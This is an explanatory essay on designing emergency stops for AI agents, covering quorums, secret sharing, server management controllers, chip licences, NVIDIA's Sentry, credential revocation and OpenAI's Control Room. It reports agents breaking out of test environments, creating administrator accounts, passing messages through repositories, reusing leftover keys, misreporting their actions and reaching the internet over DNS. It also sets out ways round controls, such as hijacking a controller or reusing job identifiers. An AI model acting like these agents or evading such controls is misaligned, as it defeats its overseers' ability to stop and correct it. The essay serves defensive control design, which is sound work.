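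Service tokens, which let software issue commands without a login page, gave customers a simpler remedy. Cloudflare explains that customers who held them could still get in. The owner of a stop console could keep such a token in a safe and restrict it to the stop command. The token would work without the login page or anything that page depends on, and a thief who found it could halt the agents but not restart them.

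### Approval by several people

An emergency account gives a lot of power to whoever opens the safe that holds its credentials. A *quorum* spreads that power by requiring approval from k of n named people, such as any three out of five. In the simplest version, the software keeps a list of those people and waits for three of them to approve before it acts.

A company can also lock itself out this way. In Entra, an administrator's powers can stay inactive until somebody approves their use. Microsoft warns that if every administrator's powers are inactive and the company has named no approvers, nobody can activate them. It therefore recommends keeping emergency accounts' powers permanently active.

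*Secret sharing* splits the key itself into shares, so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The usual method uses geometry. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of five people should be able to recover it. The company draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at height 7 and rises by 3 at each step, reaching 10 after one step, 13 after two, and so on up to 22 after five. Each person receives one of these five points.

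Two people can draw the line through their points and follow it back to the axis. Between the points at two and five steps, the line rises by 9, or 3 per step, so it must start at 13 − 6 = 7. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through her point could start at any height on the axis. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that removes any hint a single point might give. If recovery should take three people, the company uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

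Once the shares are combined, whoever holds the rebuilt key can reuse it without asking anyone. Approvals don't have this weakness, because the software can require new ones for each action. Secret sharing therefore suits a backup that may be needed once in ten years, and approvals suit decisions that come up every month. However, approvals require running software that nobody has tampered with, whereas shares can be stored on paper.

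### The arithmetic for five key holders

Suppose five people each hold a key to the console. Each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the team needs her. For now, assume these events are independent.

If any two of the five keys are enough for access, the chance that a thief gets none is 0.99^5, or 95.099%. The chance that he gets exactly one is 5 × 0.01 × 0.99^4, or 4.803%, because he could take it from any of the five holders. The remaining 0.098% is the chance that he gets at least two and gains wrongful access.

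The team loses access if four or all five holders are unreachable:

P(loss of access, two of five) = 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.046%

The same method gives the other thresholds.

| Keys needed | Wrongful access | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 0.098% | 0.046% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.000005% | 8.1% |
| Five of five | almost zero | 41% |

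A single key with a single holder would have a 1% chance of wrongful access and a 10% chance of loss of access. Requiring any two of five keys would cut the risk of theft by a factor of about ten and the risk of losing access because holders are unreachable by a factor of more than 200. In Eyal's wallet example, an owner with two keys had to choose which failure to guard against, but five keys are enough to guard against both.

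Each additional key required, up to four, makes theft roughly 50 to 200 times less likely and loss of access about 10 to 50 times more likely. Requiring all five keys would lock the team out in two out of five emergencies.

### What the five keys may have in common

These figures are much worse if one event can affect several keys. Suppose all five holders work in one building, and a fire alarm or network failure makes them all unreachable 0.5% of the time. When two of the five keys are required, the chance of losing access rises from 0.046% to about 0.55%, and no threshold can bring it below 0.5%.

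A shared vendor creates the same problem for theft. If a flaw in the vendor's hardware keys has a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker copy all of them, the risk that an attacker obtains enough keys when three of five are required rises from 0.001% to 0.101%. Requiring all five would lower it only to 0.1%.

The risk from a shared employer is harder to quantify. One senior manager may be able to persuade three subordinates to approve something they would each have refused a stranger. The employer's identity provider is a bigger risk. An administrator who can attach new keys to three approvers' accounts can satisfy a three-of-five rule alone, and so can an AI agent with the same permission. The company can prevent this by keeping the approvers' keys outside the identity provider and requiring a quorum to replace any of them.

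### A quorum in practice: the DNS root key

Using the root key of DNS, the internet's address book, has required a quorum since 2010. Computers rely on digital signatures that trace back to this key to check that nobody has altered the answers DNS gives them. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, manages the key through its IANA service at two sites, in California and Virginia. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that it usually holds four ceremonies a year and held the 58th in July 2025. A typical ceremony signs the working keys that DNS will need at its top level for three months.

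IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires smart cards belonging to three of seven officers, who come from separate organisations outside ICANN. (KSK stands for key signing key.) RIPE NCC (2020) reports that each card stays in a deposit box inside a safe at the site, and its officer keeps the mechanical key to the box. Another safe holds the hardware security modules, which contain the root key. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone tampers with them.

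All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in the policy, so a limit on wrong guesses would add no protection. The root key's safety depends on the safes, the box keys and the people watching.

IANA sets a higher threshold for rebuilding the root key. If the modules fail and it has to restore the root key from encrypted backups, it may need five of the seven people who each hold a share of the key that decrypts them. The policy doesn't explain the difference, but a rebuilt key is presumably more dangerous than a single signature because somebody could copy it. The share holders prove every year that they still have their shares. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* also asks them to travel to a ceremony about every five years to test or update their cards.

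Under the probabilities assumed for the console, requiring any three of seven holders would give about a 0.003% chance of wrongful access and a 0.018% chance of losing access. Compared with three of five, the two extra holders more than triple the small risk of wrongful access but make loss of access almost 50 times less likely. This calculation leaves out the causes of IANA's two serious problems in 2020.

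IANA had scheduled its 40th ceremony for 12 February. The day before, workers were replacing the old locks on the safes when one safe would not open. In Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (2020), Kim Davies, who runs IANA's services, recalls that the lock accepted the combination but the bolt didn't move. Drilling through it took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the attempt set off anti-burglary mechanisms. The ceremony began at 5 p.m. on Saturday 15 February, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020).

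Three officers were able to stay on, as one of them relates in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). That was the minimum, although IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* sets a target of at least four. The officers had turned up, but a piece of steel they all depended on had failed. The delay did no harm because the schedule leaves plenty of spare time.

The pandemic then kept the officers from attending. IANA considered using three officers' cards in their absence, either by having them send in their box keys or by drilling the boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the system. Damas, one of the officers, thought staff would most likely force the boxes open while everyone else watched. Kühne reports that in the end four officers transferred their credentials to IANA staff and took part remotely, and the staff signed enough material for nine months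 instead of three. For that ceremony, employees of one organisation held more than enough credentials for a quorum, which the rule about separate organisations normally prevents.

A way around the officers remains in the written procedures. If they can't attend and a signature is about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff film the event and drill the deposit boxes. In the notation used earlier:

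signing ⇐ staff who can open the safes AND (three officers OR a drill)

The staff can act without the officers, but it is hard for them to do so unnoticed. The officers mainly make misuse easy to notice, which works well for a key whose signatures anyone on the internet can inspect. A company that requires a quorum to restart its agents will need a similar fallback for when too few holders answer, and it should make that fallback slow and visible to everyone on the team.

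### One person to stop, several to restart

IANA expects to hold an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after announcing it. That delay is acceptable for a signature the internet will need next month but far too long for stopping an agent that is placing thousands of orders. It is therefore better to let any one operator stop an agent or reduce its permissions, and to require several to restart it or expand its permissions, than to set a single approval threshold for the whole console.

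If a company wrongly stops an AI agent, it can usually reverse the mistake, but the damage from wrongly restarting the agent or widening its permissions may be permanent. When too few people are available to approve a restart, the agent stays off, which is usually the less harmful failure.

The table understates the case for one-person stopping. If the team again faces four emergencies a year, moving from two of five to one of five lowers the yearly chance of being unable to stop an agent by only 0.18 percentage points and raises the chance of a wrongful stop by 4.8 points. On those figures, the change is worthwhile only if a missed stop does about 27 times as much harm as a wrongful one.

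But the figures assume that each holder is reachable nine times out of ten, which is optimistic at night. If each has an even chance of answering then, a two-person rule fails 19% of the time and a one-person rule 3%. With one night-time emergency a year, the one-person rule is worthwhile even if a missed stop does only a third as much harm as a wrongful one. The table also leaves out delay. The agent keeps running while the second operator wakes up, logs in and works out what her colleague is asking.

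One objection to making agents easy to stop is that it invites sabotage and false alarms. A resentful employee, or a thief with one stolen key, could halt the company's work at any time. Nervous operators might stop agents that were doing nothing wrong, and after enough false alarms their colleagues might restart agents without checking why they had been stopped.

The company can limit this damage without slowing down a real stop. The stop command should pause an agent and keep its work, so that a mistaken stop only wastes time. Every stop should carry the operator's name and alert the whole team. After a suspicious stop, the people who approve the restart can also suspend the key that triggered it, so that a saboteur can't use it again. If false alarms happen once a month and each restart takes half an hour to approve, they take up six hours of work a year, which is probably acceptable for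 a company that uses agents to repair software. Managers shouldn't punish honest mistakes, since an operator who fears for her job may hesitate during a real emergency.

These measures don't answer the objection in every setting. If an agent helps to run a hospital or a power grid, halting it suddenly could be as dangerous as letting it continue. One operator might still be allowed to block its riskier actions or hand control to a human, while a complete shutdown requires two operators. Someone has to work out in advance how each command would affect the people who rely on the system, and set the number of required approvals accordingly.

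If a company requires three approvals for a restart, its emergency account should require them too. Otherwise, a thief who opens the safe holding that account's credentials could restart everything. One person can still have the authority to stop the whole fleet with the account. An account that can rewrite the console's permissions, as a Global Administrator might, could bypass the restart rule, so the company should keep its emergency stop account separate from the one that repairs its identity provider. The safe that holds the repair account's key could have two locks, with different people holding the combinations.

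## Control through hardware: management controllers and chip licences

A stop command from the console or the emergency account normally reaches an agent through software on the server where the agent runs. If that software has crashed or the agent has taken control of it, the command may do nothing. The safety team then has to act on the machine itself.

Suppose the company with the stop console has moved its agents from rented computers to 1,000 servers of its own. It now also controls the hardware, as a cloud provider normally would.

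### A second computer inside the server

Most servers contain a *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard with its own processor, firmware and usually network port. It runs on standby power, so administrators can use it to manage a server that is switched off or unresponsive, as the security company Greenbone explains. They can turn the server on or off, reboot it or reinstall its operating system, according to TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk*. They can also open its console remotely and use it as if their screen and keyboard were plugged into the server.

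To stop a server this way, an operator logs in to the controller and chooses a gentle or forced shutdown. In a gentle shutdown, the controller sends the operating system a request to close its programs. An agent that has taken over the operating system could block that request. In a forced shutdown, the controller cuts the power, and no software on the server can prevent it. The agent loses whatever it held in memory and may leave a record half written.

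Staff at large clusters need management controllers every day to restart frozen servers, often from far away. If each server in a 1,000-server cluster freezes once a year, staff have to restart almost three a day. In an emergency, a technician who took a minute to find and unplug each server would need nearly 17 hours to stop them all. A script could send a power-off order to every controller in a few minutes.

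Cutting a server's power may not end the agent's work. Clusters use a scheduler, a program that moves a job to another server when its own fails, and the scheduler may treat a deliberate shutdown as a failure. The team therefore also has to halt the scheduler or switch off every server it could use.

### A network of its own

A controller is most useful when the main network is down, so it needs separate cables and switches and a separate route to the operators. Many servers allow the controller to share the main network port, which saves cabling but means that one fault can cut off both the server and the controller. Even a separate network can fail at the same time as the main one, as Facebook's did in 2021.

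The controllers' logins shouldn't depend on the company's identity provider either. A local account on each controller avoids that, but the company must then store 1,000 passwords somewhere that doesn't depend on the cluster.

The separate network also keeps intruders away. The controller works beneath the operating system, where, as TechSpot points out, security software on the server can neither detect nor block an attack. An intruder who gets into the controller can reinstall a server without ever logging in to it:

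control of the server ⇐ server login OR controller login

### The MegaRAC flaw

Several server manufacturers use MegaRAC, controller firmware made by the American company AMI. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker bypass authentication. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, on the standard severity scale (The Hacker News, 2025).

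According to Eclypsium, an attacker could control the server remotely, install malware or ransomware, tamper with firmware and permanently disable parts of the motherboard. Neither a strong password nor a strict lockout limit protected against this.

The attack could come over the network or from inside the server, through its internal connection to the controller. For a company running AI agents, the internal route is more worrying because a separate management network doesn't block it. An agent with enough permissions on a vulnerable server might have taken over the controller that operators would use to switch it off, then tried to attack the other controllers on the same network.

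On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and gave federal agencies until 16 July to act. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, CISA required them to apply the vendor's mitigations, follow federal guidance for cloud services, or stop using the product if no mitigation existed.

AMI had released its patches on 11 March, more than three months before the listing. Owners couldn't install them until each server manufacturer issued an update for its own machines, which Greenbone reported HPE and Lenovo had done. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*, the update also takes time to test and requires downtime, but owners shouldn't rely on isolating the controllers instead. If the company updates 50 servers at a time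 and each batch takes half an hour, all 1,000 will take ten hours. The team can't use a controller to stop its server while the controller restarts, which is a good reason to work in batches.

SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* notes that the flaw resembles another authentication bypass in AMI's firmware, which Eclypsium disclosed in summer 2023. After two such flaws in less than two years, a company should plan for a third. It could buy half its servers with different firmware, so that one flaw would expose only 500 of them, but it would then have to keep two products up to date.

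### Limiting what the controllers can do

CISA's instructions deal with one flaw. A company can reduce the damage from the next one in advance by putting the controllers on a network that agents and office computers can't reach, and by making operators enter through a gateway that requires a hardware key. Where the server allows it, the company can also disable the internal connection that let attackers reach the controller from the operating system.

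A thief with full access to the controllers can do much more harm than one who can only pause agents. He could ruin 1,000 motherboards, which the company might need weeks to replace. The argument for letting any one operator stop the agents therefore doesn't justify giving each operator full control of the hardware. Controllers usually offer accounts with limited permissions, so the safety team can have one that switches servers off but can't reinstall them or change their firmware. That would limit the damage from a stolen password, though perhaps not from a flaw like the one in MegaRAC.

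An attacker who replaces a controller's firmware may also lock the operators out of it. The operators then need someone in the building who can cut the power and knows which switch to use. An attacker can't disable this safeguard remotely, but it requires the company to staff the building at night.

### A chip that needs a licence

A server's owner can stop it through its management controller, but an AI system or an intruder may have taken over the controller, and some owners may not want to stop the server. Advocates of controls inside the AI chip want a stop mechanism that doesn't depend on the server's software or the owner's cooperation.

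In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a chip that would run only with a valid "operating license". Without a license, an AI system would lose the computing power it needs. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

A renewable licence could work like this:

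- *Issue.* The issuer writes a short message that names one chip and an expiry date, then signs it with a private signing key. The chip contains the matching public key.
- *Check.* A protected part of the chip verifies the signature, the chip's identity and the date. If the licence didn't name a chip, one copy would work on all of them. The chip also needs a clock that nobody can set back.
- *Expiry.* The server's software regularly requests a new licence, and the chip stops working if none arrives before the old one runs out.
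- *Refusal.* To stop a chip, the issuer declines to renew its licence.

The issuer can stop a licensed chip by withholding its next licence. The chip *fails closed*, meaning that it stops when it can't get permission, so an AI system that cuts the network connection also cuts off the licence the chip needs to keep running. A system that waits for a stop command *fails open*, because cutting the connection can block the command and leave the system running.

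This is an advantage over every other override so far, but it also means an ordinary outage at the issuer can stop the chips. The length of the licence determines how serious that risk is.

| Licence length | Renewed every | Longest wait after a refusal | Outage the chips can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| One day | Hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 30 days | Day | 30 days | 29 days |

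The last two columns are almost the same because the chip can't distinguish a refusal from an outage. If chips can keep working for a day without the issuer, a dangerous system may also run for a day after the issuer refuses to renew its licence. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 lasted more than five hours from the first errors to full recovery. A similar failure at the issuer would have stopped chips with one-hour licences, but not those with one-day licences.

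Licences are therefore a poor way to stop an agent that is deleting records now. They are better suited to slower emergencies, such as the loss of the team's other controls over a cluster or the theft of the chips.

Licensing also doesn't restrict chips that work without a licence. An AI system that can copy itself might move to older hardware, or to a country that doesn't require licences. CNAS therefore suggests that countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would have to coordinate so that every such chip has the mechanism.

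### If the signing key is stolen or lost

A thief with the signing key can issue licences for any chip, including those the issuer has refused. Those chips keep running, so refusing a licence no longer works as an override. The key alone doesn't let the thief stop other people's chips, because the real issuer can still renew their licences. If the chips also accepted signed stop orders, a thief with the key for those orders could stop them all.

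To recover from a theft, the issuer needs a new key, and the chips need the public key that matches it. They could receive it in a firmware update signed by the manufacturer. But the thief won't install the update on chips he controls, so they will continue to accept his licences. The ability to update the firmware also creates another way round the licence:

chip runs ⇐ valid licence OR firmware that skips the check

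The manufacturer must therefore protect its firmware key as carefully as the issuer protects the licence key.

If the issuer loses the signing key, nobody can renew a licence. With one-day licences, every chip that depends on the key stops within a day, however responsibly its owner uses it. A spare key that the chips also accept prevents this, but a thief could also steal the spare.

A chip could instead require licences from any two of three independent issuers. A thief would then need two issuers' keys to run a chip, and the chip could keep running if one issuer lost its key. Any two issuers could still stop a chip by refusing to renew its licences. Each issuer could also require a quorum to use its key, as ICANN does for the DNS root key.

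Who issues the licences matters even if nobody steals or loses a key. Licences issued by the owner may help against a runaway AI system but can't restrain a reckless owner. If the manufacturer issues them, customers everywhere depend on one company to stay in business and keep its servers running. A government that issued them could restrain reckless owners, but foreign customers might fear that it would stop their chips during a dispute.

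### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA, which designs the most widely used AI chips, opposes switches inside them. In mid-2025 a US lawmaker proposed requiring location checks on AI chips and restricting their startup, to prevent the chips from being smuggled into China, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. China's regulator then summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that NVIDIA responded in August with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber.

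NVIDIA's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", a single point of failure and a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip designed to give the US government access through keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government backdoor undermined users' trust. NVIDIA accepts remote controls that users choose, such as the feature that erases a lost phone.

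The MegaRAC flaw supports part of this argument. The firmware lets server owners control their machines remotely, and an error in it could give attackers the same control. AMI could issue a patch, but a flaw in a chip's permanent circuits might last as long as the chip.

Other parts of NVIDIA's argument are weaker. It objects to controls that can disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent, but a licence scheme could be public, with its terms known to every buyer. Requiring several issuers would make the scheme less of a single point of failure. NVIDIA's post also lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar as uses of its chips, but the CNAS proposal concerns cutting-edge AI chips, so it might not cover many of those machines.

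NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers. That doesn't make its security argument wrong, but a rule that only the user should control the switch doesn't account for users who misuse the chips or have lost control of them.

The company's fleet-monitoring software follows the same rule. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it can show where chips are running but can't disable them, and that customers decide whether to install it.

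### Sentry, a watchdog outside the chip

On 28 September 2026 NVIDIA launched Sentry, which can use separate hardware to cut off an AI agent. In a technical post that day, NVIDIA (2026) cited recent cases in which agents had broken out of test environments and some had misreported their actions. It concluded that agents need independent security controls.

Sentry is software that runs on BlueField-4, a *data processing unit* (a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic). In NVIDIA's design, the agent's harness runs on one set of processors and the AI model on another, and BlueField-4 sits on the only path between them (NVIDIA, 2026). Sentry reads the messages in both directions and compares them with the operator's rules. It also inspects the memory of the environment the agent runs in, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account of its actions.

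If an agent tries to cross its permitted boundary, Sentry can quarantine it "in milliseconds", according to NVIDIA's announcement. An agent cut off from its model can't decide what to do next. A program it has already started might keep running on the server, but Sentry can also block access to outside tools and data.

The figure comes from the company itself and measures how fast Sentry acts, not how often it recognises a problem. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German report, considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour. For example, an agent that does harm by deleting records it is allowed to delete may not break any rule. Despite its headline, Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry as a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

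Sentry is largely consistent with what NVIDIA wrote in 2025. It isn't part of the AI chip, and Hardwareluxx notes that the operator's policies determine what it blocks. Sentry restrains the agent for the owner, whereas a licence from an outside issuer could also restrain the owner. NVIDIA has therefore accepted the case for a stop that the agent can't override, but not the case for one that the owner can't override either.

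Some of its 2025 objections also apply to Sentry. A processor on the only path to the model is a single point of failure for that server. If the processor breaks, the agent stops. If only the Sentry software crashes, the processor might continue to pass traffic and leave the agent unwatched, so a buyer should ask whether this happens and test it. Like a management controller, BlueField-4 is a second computer with power over the first. A flaw like the one in MegaRAC could let an intruder cut off every agent or switch off the rules that restrain them.

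False alarms can stop agents even when there is no intruder. If the company's agents send a million messages a day and Sentry wrongly blocks one in 10,000, it will interrupt legitimate work 100 times a day. Operators might respond by loosening the rules until Sentry misses real problems.

People also set and change the rules through accounts. According to NVIDIA, a product from the software company ServiceNow lets a business revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, 2026). Anyone who takes over an account with that power could stop the agents just as quickly.

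Misuse of an approver's account can also weaken the restrictions. OpenShell, NVIDIA's companion software, confines agents on the server itself, and NVIDIA says that teams can use Slack, a workplace chat service, to approve an agent's requests for more permissions. An intruder who persuades a help desk to reset an approver's Slack login might then grant those permissions, as might an agent that can use the approver's computer while she is logged in. Sentry would still enforce its own rules, but it might not stop an agent from using permissions that an approver appeared to have granted.

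## Stopping a running AI system and withdrawing its credentials

A stop command can fail even when an authorized operator issues it and the system confirms it. In *Unexpected behavior in background responses API*, Sanjeet (2025) describes cancelling a background job on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The service marked the job as cancelled, but a few minutes later reported it as completed and returned the full answer. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that this was a known limitation.

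An unwanted payment or deletion may do much more harm than an unwanted answer, so a safety team needs to know exactly what its stop command stops.

### Four ways to intervene

To keep working, an agent needs a running harness, output from a model, and credentials for the systems it acts on. An operator can take away any of these, but then has to deal with whatever the agent has already done.

*Ending the process* closes the program that contains the harness. A forced end takes effect at once, but many services only send a stop request, which the program detects at its next checkpoint. Galtea's *Cancel a job* describes one such service, where a cancelled job starts no further work but doesn't undo what it has already done. Ending the harness may also leave a separate program running if the agent started one earlier.

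*Refusing model output* leaves the harness running but gives it nothing new to act on. NVIDIA's Sentry does this by cutting an agent off from its model. The servers that run the model can also do it, because the harness sends them a request for each step.

*Revoking credentials* lets the agent keep reasoning but blocks its access to the systems where it could do harm. This is the most selective of the four methods, because an operator can withdraw an agent's access to customer records while letting it continue to repair software.

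*Undoing or halting actions already sent* means recalling an order, restoring deleted records from a backup or asking a bank to hold a payment. OpenAI describes an internal test in which a model was told to post its results only to Slack, but followed the test's public instructions and submitted the results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Switching off the model afterwards would not have withdrawn the submission.

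OpenAI's product documentation *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers that when an alert marks a request as paused, OpenAI has registered a block. The mark doesn't confirm that the work has stopped or that anything has reversed the agent's earlier actions, so developers have to check their own applications.

Suppose an agent at the company with the stop console misreads a stock report and starts a script that sends a supplier one order every ten seconds. Refusing model output doesn't stop the script, and ending the harness may not stop it either. Revoking the agent's login to the supplier stops new orders once the change takes effect in the supplier's system. After ten minutes, the supplier already has 60 orders, which somebody has to cancel by telephone.

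If the team knows which credential the agent is using to do damage, it should revoke that one first. If it doesn't know, it should start by blocking the model's output to the agent, because the agent can't make new decisions without the model, whatever credentials it has collected. The team can then look for the credentials without racing the agent. It still has to revoke them, since another agent might find and use them later.

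### Why a revoked credential can still work

A service can check a token by asking the issuer at each request, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. Alternatively, the service can check the issuer's signature and the token's expiry date itself. This is faster and keeps working when the issuer is down, but a revoked token remains usable until it expires.

Many agents also hold a *refresh token*, a longer-lived secret that they exchange for new access tokens. If an operator revokes only the access token, the agent can immediately get another.

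Even a service that checks credentials with the issuer may not do so every time. To reduce traffic, it may store the result in a *cache*, a temporary memory, and reuse it for seconds or minutes. During that time, it continues to accept a credential that the issuer has since revoked.

Revoking a credential disables every copy of it, but the team has to know that the agent has that credential. An agent may have found a password in a log file or received one from another agent. The credential may also belong to another company, in which case only that company can revoke it.

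A stolen signing key is the worst case, because whoever holds it can issue new credentials as fast as the team revokes the old ones. The team has to replace the key first. Every service that trusted the old key must then stop accepting it, which may log out the operators along with the agents. The operators need a way to log in again that doesn't depend on the old key.

For an ordinary credential, the time to regain control is roughly:

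time to stop = detection + decision + longest cache or token lifetime

The last term is a maximum because the lifetimes of separate caches and tokens count down at the same time. The lifetimes add up when one cache or token is used to obtain another. If a server caches an agent's permission to get new tokens for five minutes, and each token lasts an hour, the agent can get one in the fifth minute and use it until the 65th.

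With many agents, the wait for the last token to expire is usually close to the worst case the formula gives. A one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average when the team revokes it. If 50 agents got their tokens at random times, the last token to expire will have about 59 minutes left.

In the supplier example, assume it takes 15 minutes to detect the false orders and 30 minutes to decide what to do. The table shows how many orders go out before the agent loses access.

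| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Expiry | Total | Orders sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 105 min | 630 |
| Five-minute tokens | 15 min | 30 min | 5 min | 50 min | 300 |
| Instant revocation | 15 min | 30 min | none | 45 min | 270 |
| Five-minute tokens, revoked before anyone investigates | 15 min | none | 5 min | 20 min | 120 |

Shortening token lifetimes from one hour to five minutes prevents 330 orders, and instant revocation prevents only another 30. Once tokens last five minutes, deciding faster helps much more than shortening them further. Short tokens have the same drawback as short chip licences, because an outage at the identity provider soon stops the agent.

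### How OpenAI regained control in July 2026

OpenAI had to do all of this in July 2026, after agents in its internal security tests reached Hugging Face's systems. The following month, it published a technical report on the incident, describing its response in detail.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity linked to one of its security evaluations |
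| 20 July | Responders remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disable 311 software repositories that the agents used to exchange messages, and block the evaluation |
| 23 July | By this date, staff report that they have shut down all workloads of the model family and locked down its weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
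| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family |

The report doesn't explain why OpenAI had to stop the model's inference (running it to produce output) on 25 July if all the family's workloads were off by 23 July. The later step may have covered more, since it included derived models. Staff may have missed the checkpoint of 29 July because it had little traffic.

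Agents had been reaching the internet again since 8 July, so detection took 11 days. Finding and stopping everything took another 10 days. OpenAI needed a list of what was running, and nine days after its first containment measures the list was still incomplete. How fast a stop command travels had little to do with either delay.

A company can't easily fill this gap by watching how busy its processors are. In August, when OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments, the processors allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, so total use barely changed.

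The incident also shows why removing accounts may not be enough, because agents had regained administrator access with key material left over from earlier activity. Some access tokens issued on 9 July were valid for a year, so waiting for them to expire would have taken until July 2027. OpenAI cut the affected environment off from the server that had issued the tokens, which presumably made them useless there.

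OpenAI could have stopped its agents sooner, but it couldn't have revoked some of the credentials by itself. When responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files, they had to contact Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the evaluation. An alert on 27 June led responders to it, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. Revoking credentials faster wouldn't have corrected that decision. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The timeline comes from the company itself, though it says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate the key findings.

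### Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system for refusing model output to research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks these jobs and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code asks Control Room for an identifier and names an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
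2. The job attaches this identifier to every request it sends to an inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. At the next check Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses to produce any output.

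This resembles a 35-second chip licence, except that software checks it. The delay comes from a cache. If a job sends an engine 100 requests a second, an engine that caches its permission for 35 seconds checks with Control Room once instead of 3,500 times. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. It could send each stop straight to the engines and keep the cache's expiry as a fallback if the message doesn't arrive.

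OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research code is decentralised and changes often, while requests for output pass through a few uniform routes (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). A researcher's mistake in a new experiment is therefore unlikely to disable the stop. One stop also covers every model and engine that a job uses.

The job's own code keeps running after a stop. If the model has already written a script and the job has started it, the script can keep using its credentials and network connections. Control Room therefore performs only one of the four acts, and the team may still need to end the process, revoke its credentials and repair the damage.

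A stopped job could get its output back by using another job's identifier or registering again under a new one, so both also have to be hard to do. One safeguard would be to refuse new identifiers under the same safety case until someone has reviewed the stop.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research. Raj reports that the company's customer-facing models run on more centralised infrastructure, which already had its own means of taking a model down. A model that somebody starts outside Control Room would run without requesting permission. The Insider's Russian report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, says that OpenAI continually checks for such models. These checks seem essential after July, when it took until the 29th to find the last checkpoint.

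Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have tested the 35-second figure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent results under different operating conditions. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### Thirty-five seconds after thirty minutes

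The 35-second delay in Control Room begins only when a person or a system orders a stop. Under the plan in OpenAI's August report, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That limit is about 51 times as long as the delay in Control Room.

Detection takes time too. OpenAI's monitors review the most sensitive work when an agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier messages to save space. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. Under the August plan, OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor's finding. If each stage took the full time given in these figures, an agent could run for 90 minutes and 35 seconds, and the 35 seconds would be 0.6% of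 that total.

In practice, detection has been faster than that and the response slower. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Yeniçağ's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları DNS protokolü üzerinden internete sızdı*, a Turkish report, states that the breach occurred at 9:50, the top-priority alert came at 10:02, and staff stopped the run by hand at 12:34. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes.

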